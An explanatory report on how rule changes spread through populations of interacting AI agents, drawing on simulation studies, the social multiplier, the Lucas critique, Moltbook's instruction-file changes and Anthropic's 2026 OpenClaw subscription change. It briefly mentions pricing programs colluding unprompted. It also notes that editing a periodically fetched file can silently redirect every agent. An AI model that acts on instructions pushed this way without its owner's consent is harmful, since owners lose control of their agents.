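# How one rule change spreads through a population of interacting AI agents

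## How a rule change passes from agent to agent

In April 2026 Germany limited fuel stations to one price increase a day, at noon, to shield motorists from soaring oil prices, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. The rule raised the stations' margin on gasoline by five to six cents a liter, according to the first evaluation, ZEW's *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026).

This could happen even if every station followed the rule exactly, because each station sets its price based on the prices at nearby stations. Populations of automated agents have the same problem, except that they can respond much faster and many of them run on the same few models.

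An *agent* here means a program that chooses its own actions, anything from a short pricing algorithm to a language model that uses tools. An *LLM agent* is one whose decisions come from a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an LLM agent as running a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. Its observations include other agents' work, which is how a rule change passes between them.

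A *rule-setter* is a platform, exchange, regulator or AI provider that can change a rule for all the agents at once. A *rule change* is a dated change to one price, limit, penalty or procedure that applies to the whole population. A typical example is a new *rate limit*, a cap on how many actions an agent may take in a given time.

Suppose a rate limit tightens and one agent adjusts to it while every other agent behaves as before. The change in that agent's behavior is the *direct effect*. In practice the others adjust too, and then the agents respond to each other's adjustments. The further change this causes is the *second-order effect*, and a chain of such responses through a population is a *cascade*. Both depend on *coupling*, which is any link through which one agent's action alters what another agent sees, earns or can do. Without coupling, a rule-setter could test the rule on a few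 typical agents and scale up the result.

When agents interact, the effect of a rule change on the whole population can't be found by adding up its effects on each agent alone. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, use the term *emergent behavior* for system behavior that nobody can deduce from the individual parts. They add that the overall result may not be good even if each part behaves well.

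### From one response to the next

A rule change alters which action is best for each agent. As the agents act, they change their shared surroundings, such as prices, queue lengths and where attention goes. They then observe these new conditions, which the rule-setter did not choose, and respond again.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a small version of this with simulated servers. Sixteen LLM agents each had one job to complete. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. The experimenters varied whether the agents saw a public count of the previous round's requests, successes and rejections at each server.

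With the counts displayed, all sixteen agents first chose server A, which rejected ten of them. All ten moved to B, which had been idle. B accepted two, and the other eight went back to A. All twelve groups followed this sequence. Without the counts, the rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the groups finished their jobs sooner. Moving to the idle server was the right choice for one rejected agent acting alone, but when ten moved at once, they competed for two places and left six empty at A.

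Attention works in a similar way on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In its first twelve days of data, *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found upvotes far more concentrated than posts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one account has everything, was 0.992 for upvotes and 0.601 for posts. Public vote counts and trending feeds make popular accounts more visible, which brings them more votes, and agents can act on those signals at machine speed. The concentration doesn't prove that this feedback occurs. Some of it might appear without any trending feed, because language models learn from text in which people defer to popular accounts.

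### What links the agents

Sellers affect one another when they compete for the same customers. When one seller cuts its price, its rivals lose buyers until they cut theirs too, so prices tend to move together. Activity can move in opposite directions, because a trading program that withdraws from a market leaves business for the programs that stay. Pricing programs can also compete less and keep prices above the competitive level without anyone having told them to, which economists call *algorithmic collusion*.

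Agents that share a resource affect each other by crowding it. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running on the same GPT model chose each day between two identical roads. A trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and close to 100 if nearly all of them pick the same road. When the agents knew only their own past trips, one run went from a 21–29 split to 29–21 and then to 2–48. In runs like this, almost every agent changed roads every morning to avoid the previous day's congestion, which moved the congestion to the other road, and the average trip took 96 minutes.

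A rule change can spread more directly when agents copy each other. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) describes simulations in which each agent in turn saw the other agents' current choices between two meaningless options and then picked one. With 50 agents, groups running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in every simulation, though nothing favored either option. Groups running the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. These models are now old. For most of the models tested, the majority had less influence on each agent's choice as the group grew.

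Shared instructions reach every agent at once. In the road experiment, a daily tip naming the less crowded road brought the average trip down to 64 minutes. When the researchers added one sentence warning that many drivers would see the same tip and switch, the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96 percent of the agents stayed on one road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. Any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. All ten populations were still stuck when the experiment ended at round 100.

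The last form is a shared underlying model, which makes agents respond alike, so any link between them has a much larger effect. Strictly, two copies of a model that never affect each other are not coupled, and neither are two agents that merely received the same message. Reid and colleagues note that one flaw in a specification can recur in every running copy. Correct information can cause trouble in the same way. In a later stage of the server experiment, nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents learned that server A, which had room for six, had recovered. In all 24 runs, all nine went there and left server B's two places empty. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents in a group different numbers, with no instruction on how to use them, demand spread out and more jobs got done in two of the models they tested.

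People given the same road warning stayed near balance, at about 62 minutes a trip in groups of twenty. This may be because their individual habits varied more than the agents' did, though the design does not isolate that cause. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the model. Claude and Gemini agents shifted in the same direction as the GPT agents but lost only about three and five minutes, respectively. The original GPT model no longer got stuck with reasoning switched on, while a newer one, GPT-6 Luna, got stuck at its default setting even without the warning. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the second-guessing.

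### The arithmetic of a chain

A simple formula captures the basic mechanism. Suppose a platform starts to charge for posts, and each agent, with all the others held still, would post ten fewer times a day. Call this direct effect d, so d = −10. Suppose also that each agent changes its own posting by β posts for every one-post change in the average. If x is the total change in the average once everything has settled, then x must equal the direct effect plus the response to x itself:

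x = d + βx, and therefore x = d/(1 − β), for β between −1 and 1.

When others post less, agents also post less if β is positive and post more if β is negative. The table shows the change in average posting after each round, with every agent responding to the round before.

| Round | β = 0.6 | β = −0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | −16 | −5 | −19 |
| 3 | −19.6 | −7.5 | −27.1 |
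| 4 | −21.8 | −6.3 | −34.4 |
| 5 | −23.1 | −6.9 | −41.0 |
| Final | −25 | about −6.7 | −100 |

At β = 0.6, the second-order effect (−15) is larger in magnitude than the direct effect. At β = −0.5, the agents undo a third of the direct effect.

As β approaches 1, the total grows without limit and becomes very hard to predict. If the estimate of β is 0.9 but the true value could be 0.85 or 0.95, the total could be anywhere from −67 to −200. The effect also builds more slowly as β rises. It takes 5 rounds to pass 90 percent of the total when β is 0.6 but 22 rounds when β is 0.9, so an early measurement can miss most of the effect.

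The formula no longer applies at 1 and above, but the copying experiments give an idea of what happens there. Their measure of the majority's pull, also written β, plays the same role as long as the group is close to evenly split. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured that pull in nine newer models, along with each model's own bias toward one option. A group can have two stable states only where β exceeds 1, and its starting point can then decide which one it ends in. A rule change that nudges such a group may have almost no effect, or it may move the whole group to the other state.

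When β is below −1, the agents overshoot. With β = −1.2, the sequence is −10, +2, −12.4, +4.9, and the swings keep growing until some physical limit stops them. The drivers who changed roads every morning were in roughly this situation.

For β between −1 and 1, the total always has the same sign as d and is more than half its size, so responses of this kind can enlarge or shrink an effect but cannot reverse it. Overshooting can cause a temporary reversal, or the direct effect may already run against the rule-setter's intention. For example, *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) shows in a simple model that a fuel station that cannot take back a price cut until the next day has a reason to set a high initial price.

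Economists call the factor 1/(1 − β) the *social multiplier*. *The Social Multiplier* (Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman, 2002) derives it for large groups and estimates it from data on people, by comparing how strongly group averages respond to some cause with how strongly individuals do. Among randomly assigned roommates at Dartmouth College, the multiplier for joining social groups was 1.4 for a dormitory floor and 2.2 for a whole dormitory. For the link between demographics and crime, it was 1.7 across counties, 2.8 across states and 8.2 for the nation, which would need a β of about 0.88. Glaeser and his coauthors warn that they do not necessarily believe interactions are as strong as these numbers imply. Large multipliers also require agents to respond to what others *do*. If agents respond only to others' fixed traits, the chain stops after one step and the factor is 1 + β, which at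 β = 0.6 is 1.6 instead of 2.5.

The rise from floor to dormitory and from county to nation matters for anyone who tests a rule on a small scale, because a small test leaves out the links to everyone outside it. In the road experiment, for example, Ezaki and colleagues used groups of twenty, giving some agents the tip with the warning and the rest plain travel times. The average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, 69 with ten, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty, so a trial on a quarter of the agents would have looked like a success.

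β is hard to measure. Agents may change their behavior together because they respond to each other or because the same event affected all of them, and Glaeser and colleagues are pessimistic about separating the two causes without random assignment. Copies of one model make this even harder, since they would often change together even in isolation.

### When the rule changes the response

So far we have treated β as a fixed number that can be measured under the old rule and used to predict what happens under the new one. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas explained why this can fail. Forecasters at the time predicted the effects of economic policy with equations fitted to past behavior. Lucas argued that people had been responding as best they could to the policies of the time. Under a new policy their best responses change, so the old equations no longer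 predict their behavior reliably. Economists now call this argument the *Lucas critique*.

One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for investment. The standard forecast assumed that firms expected the credit to last. But governments wanted to use it as a temporary stimulus, and a firm that expects a credit to disappear will buy sooner to get it. For a credit of the same size that was on for an average of one year and off for an average of five, Lucas calculated a response about 4.5 times the standard forecast. The whole difference came from how long firms expected the credit to last. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would bring the figure down somewhat.

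For a population of agents, the critique means that a rule change can alter both d and β. The road experiment comes close to showing this. With no report, 96 percent of agents chose whichever road had been less crowded the day before. That share fell to 69 percent with published travel times, 54 percent with the tip, and 4 percent with the tip and warning, although the roads and the model stayed the same. Congestion drove agents away in the first condition but coincided with their staying put in the last, so the coupling in the formula roughly changed sign, and nobody could have predicted the last figure from the first.

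The critique has limits. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) defends forecasts from past behavior when the policy change is small and the forecast is short-term, partly because the public may take a long time to notice the change. This argument may be of little help with LLM agents, which can read a new rule as soon as it appears in their instructions. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the travel times with the tip and warning halfway through a run, no agent chose the less crowded road in the next round.

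Lucas thought that forecasters could estimate the effects of a well-understood and announced rule, but that no model could predict the effects of a series of unannounced decisions. A rule-setter who wants to predict how agents will respond therefore has some reason to publish the rule clearly and stick to it.

### What to ask about a rule change

What did the rule-setter intend? A statement from before the change is better evidence of this than an explanation given afterwards.

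How a rule change spreads may depend on what coupled the agents and what kind of agents they were. LLM agents, older pricing or trading programs, and people can respond differently to the same rule, as in the two-road game, so a result for one kind may not carry over to another.

When five people shared the roads with fifteen LLM agents, trips averaged 71 minutes overall, 80 for the agents and 44 for the people.

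The most useful cases are *natural experiments*, real rule changes whose date or reach lets researchers compare behavior with and without the rule. Where none exists, researchers can build an *agent-based model*, a simulation in which many agents follow stated rules and their interactions produce the overall outcome. Coupling also complicates the comparison, because if agents outside the rule compete with agents under it, both groups will respond to the rule and the gap between them will no longer measure its effect.

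## Posting limits and verification tests on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Moltbook is a website modeled on Reddit whose users are meant to be AI agents. Agents post, comment, and vote posts up or down in topic communities called *submolts*, while people can only watch. The site opened in late January 2026 and changed its rules at least six times in its first six weeks. Several research teams were recording the agents' activity, so there are before-and-after figures for a very large population of LLM agents. These figures need care because the same weeks brought a security breach, heavy spam and sudden worldwide attention.

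### How an edit reaches the agents

Moltbook's agents mostly run on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an LLM agent working on its owner's computer. To join, the owner sends the agent a link to skill.md, a text file on Moltbook's site. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, went through this file two days after the launch. The file gives the agent commands for registering, reading and posting directly through Moltbook's server instead of a web page. It also tells the agent to add an entry to its list of recurring tasks, so that whenever four hours have passed since its last visit, it downloads a second file, heartbeat.md, and follows the instructions there.

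Whoever edits heartbeat.md can therefore give new instructions to every agent that follows this routine, within hours and without asking the agents' owners. Willison remarked that users had better hope the site's owner never betrays them and nobody hacks the site. An edit to skill.md may spread more slowly, because each agent saves a copy when it joins and may not see the new version until it downloads the file again.

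Moltbook can also enforce a rule on its server by refusing requests that break it. This works on anything that posts, including a simple script that has never read the files.

Even an example in the files can influence where agents post. Every sample post in them goes to a submolt named "general", and 63 percent of all posts went there, although the site had 5,400 submolts. Much of this was automated cryptocurrency spam, but the other posts in "general" still made up about 23 percent of all posts on the site.

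### Six changes in a month

These counts come from *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the main study of Moltbook's rules. The researchers collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March. They also compared 41 dated copies of the instruction files from the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and found six changes. For each change, they compared the seven days before with the seven days after, except for the last, which had only four days of data afterwards. They describe all six as natural experiments and chart the results of the last four.

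The study quotes the rules but no announcement of their purpose, so the aims in this table are guesses from the wording.

| Date | Rule | Likely aim | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | Less flooding | None visible |
| 5 February | Check Moltbook every 30 minutes, not every four hours | More activity | Posts with any comment: 90.1% → 32.0% |
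| 8 February | In an agent's first 24 hours: 3 posts, 20 comments, 1 new submolt | Slower start for new accounts | First-day actions: 32.9 → 4.0 |
| 14 February | No crypto promotion in "general" | Less financial spam | Crypto posts there: 24,055 → 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Solve a math puzzle before a post becomes public; follow others more freely | Less spam, more connections | Pending posts: 28.7% → 66.8%; spam flags: 8.3% → 15.6% |
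| About 1 March | New checklist: reply first, post less, upvote more | Fewer posts, more conversation | Posts: 33,868 → 17,616 a day |

The changes came so close together that the week before or after one often includes another. For example, the week after 5 February includes the caps of 8 February, and the week before 5 February includes a shutdown of about 44 hours that followed the security breach and ended on 3 February. The Wayback Machine stores only text files, so it cannot show changes that Moltbook made on its server without mentioning them in those files.

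### The limits on commenting

The first comment limit may have had no visible effect because Moltbook did not enforce it. This is a simpler explanation than the one Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest, that an influx of new agents hid the effect. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that four accounts posted 118,199 comments on 5 February, five days after the limit appeared. The limit of 100 comments each would have allowed them 400. Li attributes the four accounts to a single operator because their comments on the same post typically came 12 seconds apart. Their share of all comments then fell from 32.1 to 0.5 percent, which Li attributes to an intervention by the platform. The six changes to the files include no such intervention.

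After the caps took effect on 8 February, new agents' first-day actions fell by 88 percent, which Zerhoudi and colleagues describe as an overnight change in newcomers' behavior. The details fit this account poorly. The average number of posts barely moved, from 3.78 to 3.57, so comments must have fallen from about 29 per new agent to 0.4. Since the cap allowed 20 comments, at most 2 percent of new agents can have reached it. New agents also still averaged more than the three posts allowed, so Moltbook cannot have held all of them to that cap.

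The comment cap could still explain the fall if a few accounts had written nearly all of the earlier comments. Agents may also have read the new rules and become more cautious. There were also far more newcomers after the change (68,629) than before it (24,478), and adding many accounts that never comment would lower the average without any agent changing its behavior. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the newcomers' total first-day comments fell by about 96 percent, from roughly 713,000 to 27,000.

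Comments across the whole site peaked at 2.2 million a day around 5 February, and at least 1.5 million of those must have come from accounts more than a day old. By 11 and 12 February, the study recorded fewer than 10,000 a day. The caps did not apply to older accounts, so they do not explain why commenting from those accounts fell too. Part of the drop may be missing data, since programs that copy the site often miss comments.

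The caps lifted after 24 hours, so a better test is to compare each agent's first day with its second. If the caps were responsible, commenting should have jumped on the second day for agents that joined after 8 February but not for those that joined earlier.

### More visits and fewer replies

The share of posts receiving any comment fell from 90.1 to 32.0 percent after the change of 5 February, which told agents to visit eight times as often. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall to crowding, with agents writing so many more posts that commenters could not keep up. This would be a second-order effect, because more visits would lead each agent to post more, and the extra posts together would leave each agent with a smaller audience.

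If the number of posts with comments had stayed constant, total posts would have had to rise 2.8-fold to produce this fall. A rise of that size is plausible, since Li puts posting at nearly 43,000 a day on 31 January, and Zerhoudi and colleagues counted up to 148,897 a day on 11 and 12 February. But crowding would explain the fall only if agents had kept commenting at roughly the same rate, and comments almost disappeared. More frequent visits should have produced more comments as well as more posts.

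The median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds after the change, although the study describes agents as responding faster, so reply speed does not support its account either. It is also unclear how many agents changed their routine. The four-hour interval was in each agent's own task list, so an agent that had already joined would probably have kept the old interval until something made it rewrite the entry.

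### The crypto ban and the verification test

The 14 February rule told agents not to post cryptocurrency promotion or financial spam in "general". Zerhoudi and colleagues call it a content filter, although the text they quote is only an instruction. Crypto posts in "general" fell by 83 percent, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. These figures imply that other posts in "general" also fell, by about 79 percent. If crypto posts had fallen at that same rate, there would have been about 5,100 a day instead of 4,167, which puts the effect of the ban closer to 18 percent than to 83 percent.

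Most of the drop came from the end of a large surge in posting, the size of which is uncertain. Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, report 371,085 posts on 9 February, more than twice the highest daily figure in Zerhoudi's data. They estimate that their program captured fewer than a tenth of those posts.

The crypto share fell further, to 15.1 percent in the week before 25 February. Older agents may have gradually learned of the ban as they downloaded skill.md again, or the people running the crypto accounts may have lost interest. In the week after 25 February, the share jumped to 53.1 percent.

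That was the week of the verification test. From 25 February, skill.md required an agent to solve a math puzzle before its post became public. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the test worked mechanically but failed to reduce spam, since the share of posts flagged as spam nearly doubled. Multiplying their percentages by the daily totals gives a different picture:

| Posts per day | Week before | Week after |
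|---|---|---|
| Verified | 7,300 | 8,700 |
| Pending | 3,500 | 21,100 |
| Failed | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| All | 12,200 | 31,600 |

The total number of posts rose by 160 percent, but about 90 percent of the additional posts were pending. If pending posts stayed hidden, as the rule intended, public posts rose by about 19 percent. The spam figure covers all posts, including pending ones. Judging the test would require the spam rate among verified posts, which the study does not give.

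It is also unclear when the test began. More than a quarter of posts from the week before were labeled pending and a tenth were labeled failed, so either some version of the test was already running or Moltbook added the labels later.

The test also does not explain why posting rose so much, since a puzzle gives an agent no obvious reason to post more. Zerhoudi and colleagues point to the looser rules on following other accounts, which came in the same edit and could have spread marginal content further, but they do not test this explanation. Agents may also have posted again when their first attempt failed to appear, which would raise both the total and pending post counts. Searching for near-identical posts from the same account would help check this.

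### The new checklist

The last change replaced the eight steps in heartbeat.md with four. The new version made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority and told agents, "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the 48 percent drop in posting directly to that sentence. But they measured the drop from the surge that followed 25 February, and agents were still posting about 45 percent more than in the week before the surge.

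The date of the change is also uncertain. The Wayback Machine first captured the new file on 5 March, and the study uses that date to split its data into before and after. But the study estimates that the change happened around 1 March, so some of the "before" days may have come after the edit.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude from all six changes that hard constraints work and that agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes a step in the checklist. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The comment limit of 31 January was nominally a hard constraint but had no visible effect. The sentence they credit with halving the number of posts is guidance, though it was in the checklist. The checklist's new top priority had no measurable effect in four days. Agents took part in 13.1 percent of discussions of their own posts before the change and 12.7 percent after it. After agents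 received an explicit instruction to upvote whatever they enjoyed, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, while the share of posts with one fell from 62.5 to 60.9 percent.

It remains plausible that agents are more likely to carry out a step they download regularly than advice in a manual they read once. Laboratory tests that vary one rule at a time are better suited to settling this.

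### Who was responding

An instruction file can affect only the agents that read it, and many accounts probably did not. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some people appeared to be posing as agents. Li tried to use the timing of posts to estimate how common human involvement was. An agent on a fixed schedule should post at regular intervals, whereas one prompted by a person will post at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between each account's posts by their mean, and classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were classed as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

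This method probably overstates the role of people, because scripts can also be irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March. They took this as a sign of automation because the accounts acted in bursts, often with less than a second between actions. Whether a person is typing prompts or a script is posting in bursts, the account isn't following heartbeat.md.

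Li tested the method mainly against the restart after the breach. Moltbook had canceled every agent's login credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 percent of those posting in the first six hours, which fits the idea that agents under close human control returned first. However, Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2 percent before the shutdown to 47.9 percent between 3 and 6 February, and attributes this to autonomous agents resuming before their owners did, which contradicts the first explanation.

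Mass registration is another problem. According to Li, the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost exactly one agent for each linked account on X, the social network that owners used to verify their agents. Both findings can be true, because Wiz counted every registration, including accounts that never posted, and one person can open many X accounts. Of the X accounts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' study, 71 percent had neither a profile picture nor a description.

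Agents that read the same file can respond very differently. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week with identical copies of a heartbeat file. When they changed only the file describing an agent's personality, average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words. A rule's effect therefore depends partly on the mix of owners and settings, which changed constantly on Moltbook. Of the 53,809 agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues saw act at least five times, 92.7 percent had stopped more than two days before the data ended, so comparing two weeks largely means comparing different agents.

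### What passed between agents

Even if the study's figures measured the rules' effects perfectly, most would show a direct effect repeated many times. Any second-order effect would depend on how strongly the agents influence one another.

Moltbook's agents seem to interact little in conversation. In 85.6 percent of discussions in the Zerhoudi data, no comment received a reply. Only 3.3 percent of the links between agents ran in both directions, compared with 22 to 60 percent on sites for people. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) likens the site to a forum where many agents post into shared spaces but barely interact. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found mostly one-way exchanges on Moltbook and far more back-and-forth on Reddit.

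Larger discussions are more likely to include replies to comments. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that only 13.2 percent of discussions with at least 25 comments had no such replies. Reply chains still rarely went more than seven levels deep, and they hardly lengthened as discussions grew.

Agents probably affect each other more through the feed than through conversation. Li found that 85.9 percent of first contacts between two agents happened when one commented on a new post with few upvotes. If other accounts flood the feed, such a post may disappear before anyone comments on it. A posting rule can therefore affect agents that never talk to each other. This makes the crowding explanation for 5 February worth testing properly, although the existing data cannot confirm it.

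Moltbook could run a trial by having its server send different versions of heartbeat.md to randomly chosen agents. Both groups would use the same feed, so the trial should also vary the fraction of agents that receive the new version, as the road experiment varied the fraction that received its warning.

### The record to October

By the time Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, the launch boom was over. Gautam and colleagues report a median of 20,421 posts a day for March and April, close to the level in the four days after the new checklist. De Marzo and colleagues kept a longer record, which ends on 6 October, when agents were writing about 10,000 posts a day. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that.

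*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that Moltbook's homepage once advertised more than 2.8 million agents. De Marzo and colleagues found only about 185,000 that had ever posted or commented. They describe the early burst of activity as a passing effect of the launch and do not try to link the decline to particular rules. Because the population shrank so quickly, almost any limit on posting would look effective in a before-and-after comparison.

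Commenting recovered from its mid-February low. In October agents were writing several tens of thousands of comments a day, although far fewer agents were active. This suggests that the February collapse was a temporary disruption or a gap in the data rather than a lasting effect of the caps on new agents. By October only a few dozen new agents became active each day, so the caps, if still in force, affected almost no agents.

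## Anthropic's April 2026 change to what subscriptions cover

OpenClaw, the program behind most of Moltbook's agents, is free, but somebody has to pay for the language model it runs on. Until April 2026, many owners used a Claude subscription, paying the AI company Anthropic a flat monthly fee. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover OpenClaw, so owners had to pay for each request or choose another model. Unlike Moltbook's rules, which went straight to the agents, this change worked mainly through the owners, who made most of the decisions about what to run and on which model.

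The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a side project called Clawdbot, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Owners send it instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, and it can browse the web, manage a calendar and run code by itself. It works with models from many companies, so an owner can switch models without replacing the agent.

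### Why a flat price suits people better than agents

Claude's individual plans cost from $20 to $200 a month. A flat price works if most subscribers use far less than their plan allows. People usually do, because they need sleep and can read only so much while awake. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, a person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can make thousands of requests. Claude's plans capped usage in each five-hour window, but an agent that runs continuously can reach the cap in every window.

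In January the German video magazine c't 3003 ran OpenClaw on Claude Opus for a day and spent $109.55, according to Heise's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions*. The magazine paid by the *token*, the small unit of text that AI companies bill for. Thirty such days would cost about $3,300, or 16 times the price of the top plan. By comparison, Anthropic estimates that a professional developer's use of Claude Code, its coding agent, costs an average of $6 a day. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, estimated that subscriptions gave agents 15 to 30 times as much usage as the same money would buy by the token.

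These are list prices, so they don't show what Anthropic spent to serve the agents. c't was also testing OpenClaw intensively, and many owners would have used less.

This example shows how the two kinds of price affect an owner's choices. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6's token prices from April 2026, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Everything else in it is invented.

| Job | Runs a month | Tokens read / written per run | Cost per run | Worth to owner per run | Cost per month |
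|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check inbox for urgent mail | 1,440 | 50,000 / 1,000 | $0.165 | $0.05 | $237.60 |
| Write morning summary | 30 | 100,000 / 2,000 | $0.33 | $1 | $9.90 |
| Fix a software bug | 20 | 1,000,000 / 40,000 | $3.60 | $20 | $72.00 |

On a $200 plan, another run costs the owner nothing until the agent reaches a cap, so all three jobs are worth doing. At token prices, the jobs would cost $319.50 a month. Three quarters of that would go to inbox checks, which are worth only $72 to the owner. An owner who pays by the token will drop those checks and keep the other two jobs for about $82.

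If another model can check the inbox at a twentieth of the price, each check costs less than a cent and is worth running again. The owner's best option is then to send the checks to the cheaper model and the bugs to Claude. Charging by the token therefore most discourages the frequent, low-value jobs that keep an agent running all day.

### From the April cutoff to the June pause

Anthropic had restricted outside tools before April 2026. According to 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a change on Anthropic's servers early in the year suddenly stopped several of these tools from working, and new terms in mid-February limited subscription logins to Anthropic's own products.

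Anthropic emailed subscribers about the rule on the evening of Friday 3 April, and it took effect the next afternoon (Peters, 2026, *Anthropic essentially bans OpenClaw from Claude by making subscribers pay extra*). Owners could still run OpenClaw on Claude, either by buying "extra usage" on top of their plan or by using Anthropic's API, the direct connection for software, which already charged by the token. Anthropic offered each subscriber a one-time credit worth a month's fee, discounts of up to 30 percent on extra usage bought in advance, and a full refund on request.

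Anthropic soon relaxed the rule. By 21 April its staff had told the OpenClaw team that subscribers could use OpenClaw again if it ran through Claude Code's command-line program, according to ClawdBytes' *Anthropic says OpenClaw style Claude CLI usage is allowed again* (2026). The message went to developers, so owners who had already moved their agents may not have heard about it.

On 13 May Anthropic announced a separate monthly allowance for agents, to begin on 15 June. It was worth $20, $100 or $200 depending on the plan, and usage would count against it at full API prices. The largest allowance would have covered less than two days of c't's test, or 33 days of an average developer's work with Claude Code.

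Whether owners gained or lost from this depended on what they had before. Axios described it as restoring support for outside tools. Zed, whose users could still run Claude Code inside its editor on their subscriptions, called it a major cost increase for heavy users of agents.

The allowance never started. 字母榜 reported that Anthropic suspended the new system on 15 June, about two hours after a notice that it was in force. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms the pause and adds that outside tools still draw on subscription limits. This may have varied by tool. Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, complained in July that Anthropic was still billing use of another agent, Pi, by the token.

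In October Anthropic added monthly API credits to some plans but did not change the subscription rules. OpenClaw's guide to using Claude, titled *Anthropic*, describes the same arrangement and warns owners that Anthropic can change it at any time.

### Capacity or competition

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, explained the April change in a post on X: "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." Cherny wrote that capacity was limited and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products and its API.

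Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed product and then shutting out the open-source original. According to InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026), he and the investor Dave Morin tried to talk Anthropic out of the rule but only delayed it by a week. A developer quoted in the same report accepted that capacity was the problem but blamed Anthropic for selling more capacity than it had.

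There is good evidence that Anthropic was short of capacity. Briefly's *Anthropic closes door on subscription use of OpenClaw* notes that Claude had a partial outage on 6 April and that its 90-day uptime had fallen to 98.82 percent. That equals about 25 hours offline. A month later Anthropic gained the use of a SpaceX data center and immediately doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

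The same announcement raised API limits for Claude Opus, so outside tools billed by the token could benefit too. But a week later, with more capacity available, the company announced that it planned to charge API prices when subscribers used outside agents. This fits Steinberger's complaint, but there may also be a technical reason. Cherny said that Anthropic's systems were highly optimized for one kind of workload, so a request from an outside tool could cost more to serve than a similar one from Claude Code. Much of the saving comes from *caching*, which avoids processing the same opening text again with every request. Cherny had contributed code to improve OpenClaw's caching, which suggests that the aim wasn't simply to get rid of it.

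The capacity explanation is better documented, though it doesn't rule out a competitive motive. Steinberger's move to OpenAI probably did not start the dispute, since the first block came before the February change in terms, according to 字母榜.

### What owners and rivals did next

*OpenClaw Is Dead*, from the research firm Forrester, gives the clearest account of switching. In it, an analyst describes an assistant that would have cost $25 to $50 a day at the new prices. The analyst switched it to a Chinese model, Kimi 2.5, which cut the cost about twentyfold, and kept the Claude subscription for serious coding. The owner in the example above would divide the work the same way.

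Other owners responded differently:

- One with two OpenClaw agents on a $200 plan told InfoWorld's readers, through a post on X, that a switch to another model was likely.
- The developer Jared Tate planned to cancel but also reported large savings from caching and from waking the agent every 55 minutes, just before its one-hour cache expired.
- AussieClaw (2026) describes a setup in which a free model on the owner's computer handles about 90 percent of scheduled jobs and Claude does the difficult reasoning.
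- A Reddit user quoted by LobsterPack considered keeping Claude and dropping OpenClaw.

Some users also looked for workarounds, and Steinberger shared some, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*.

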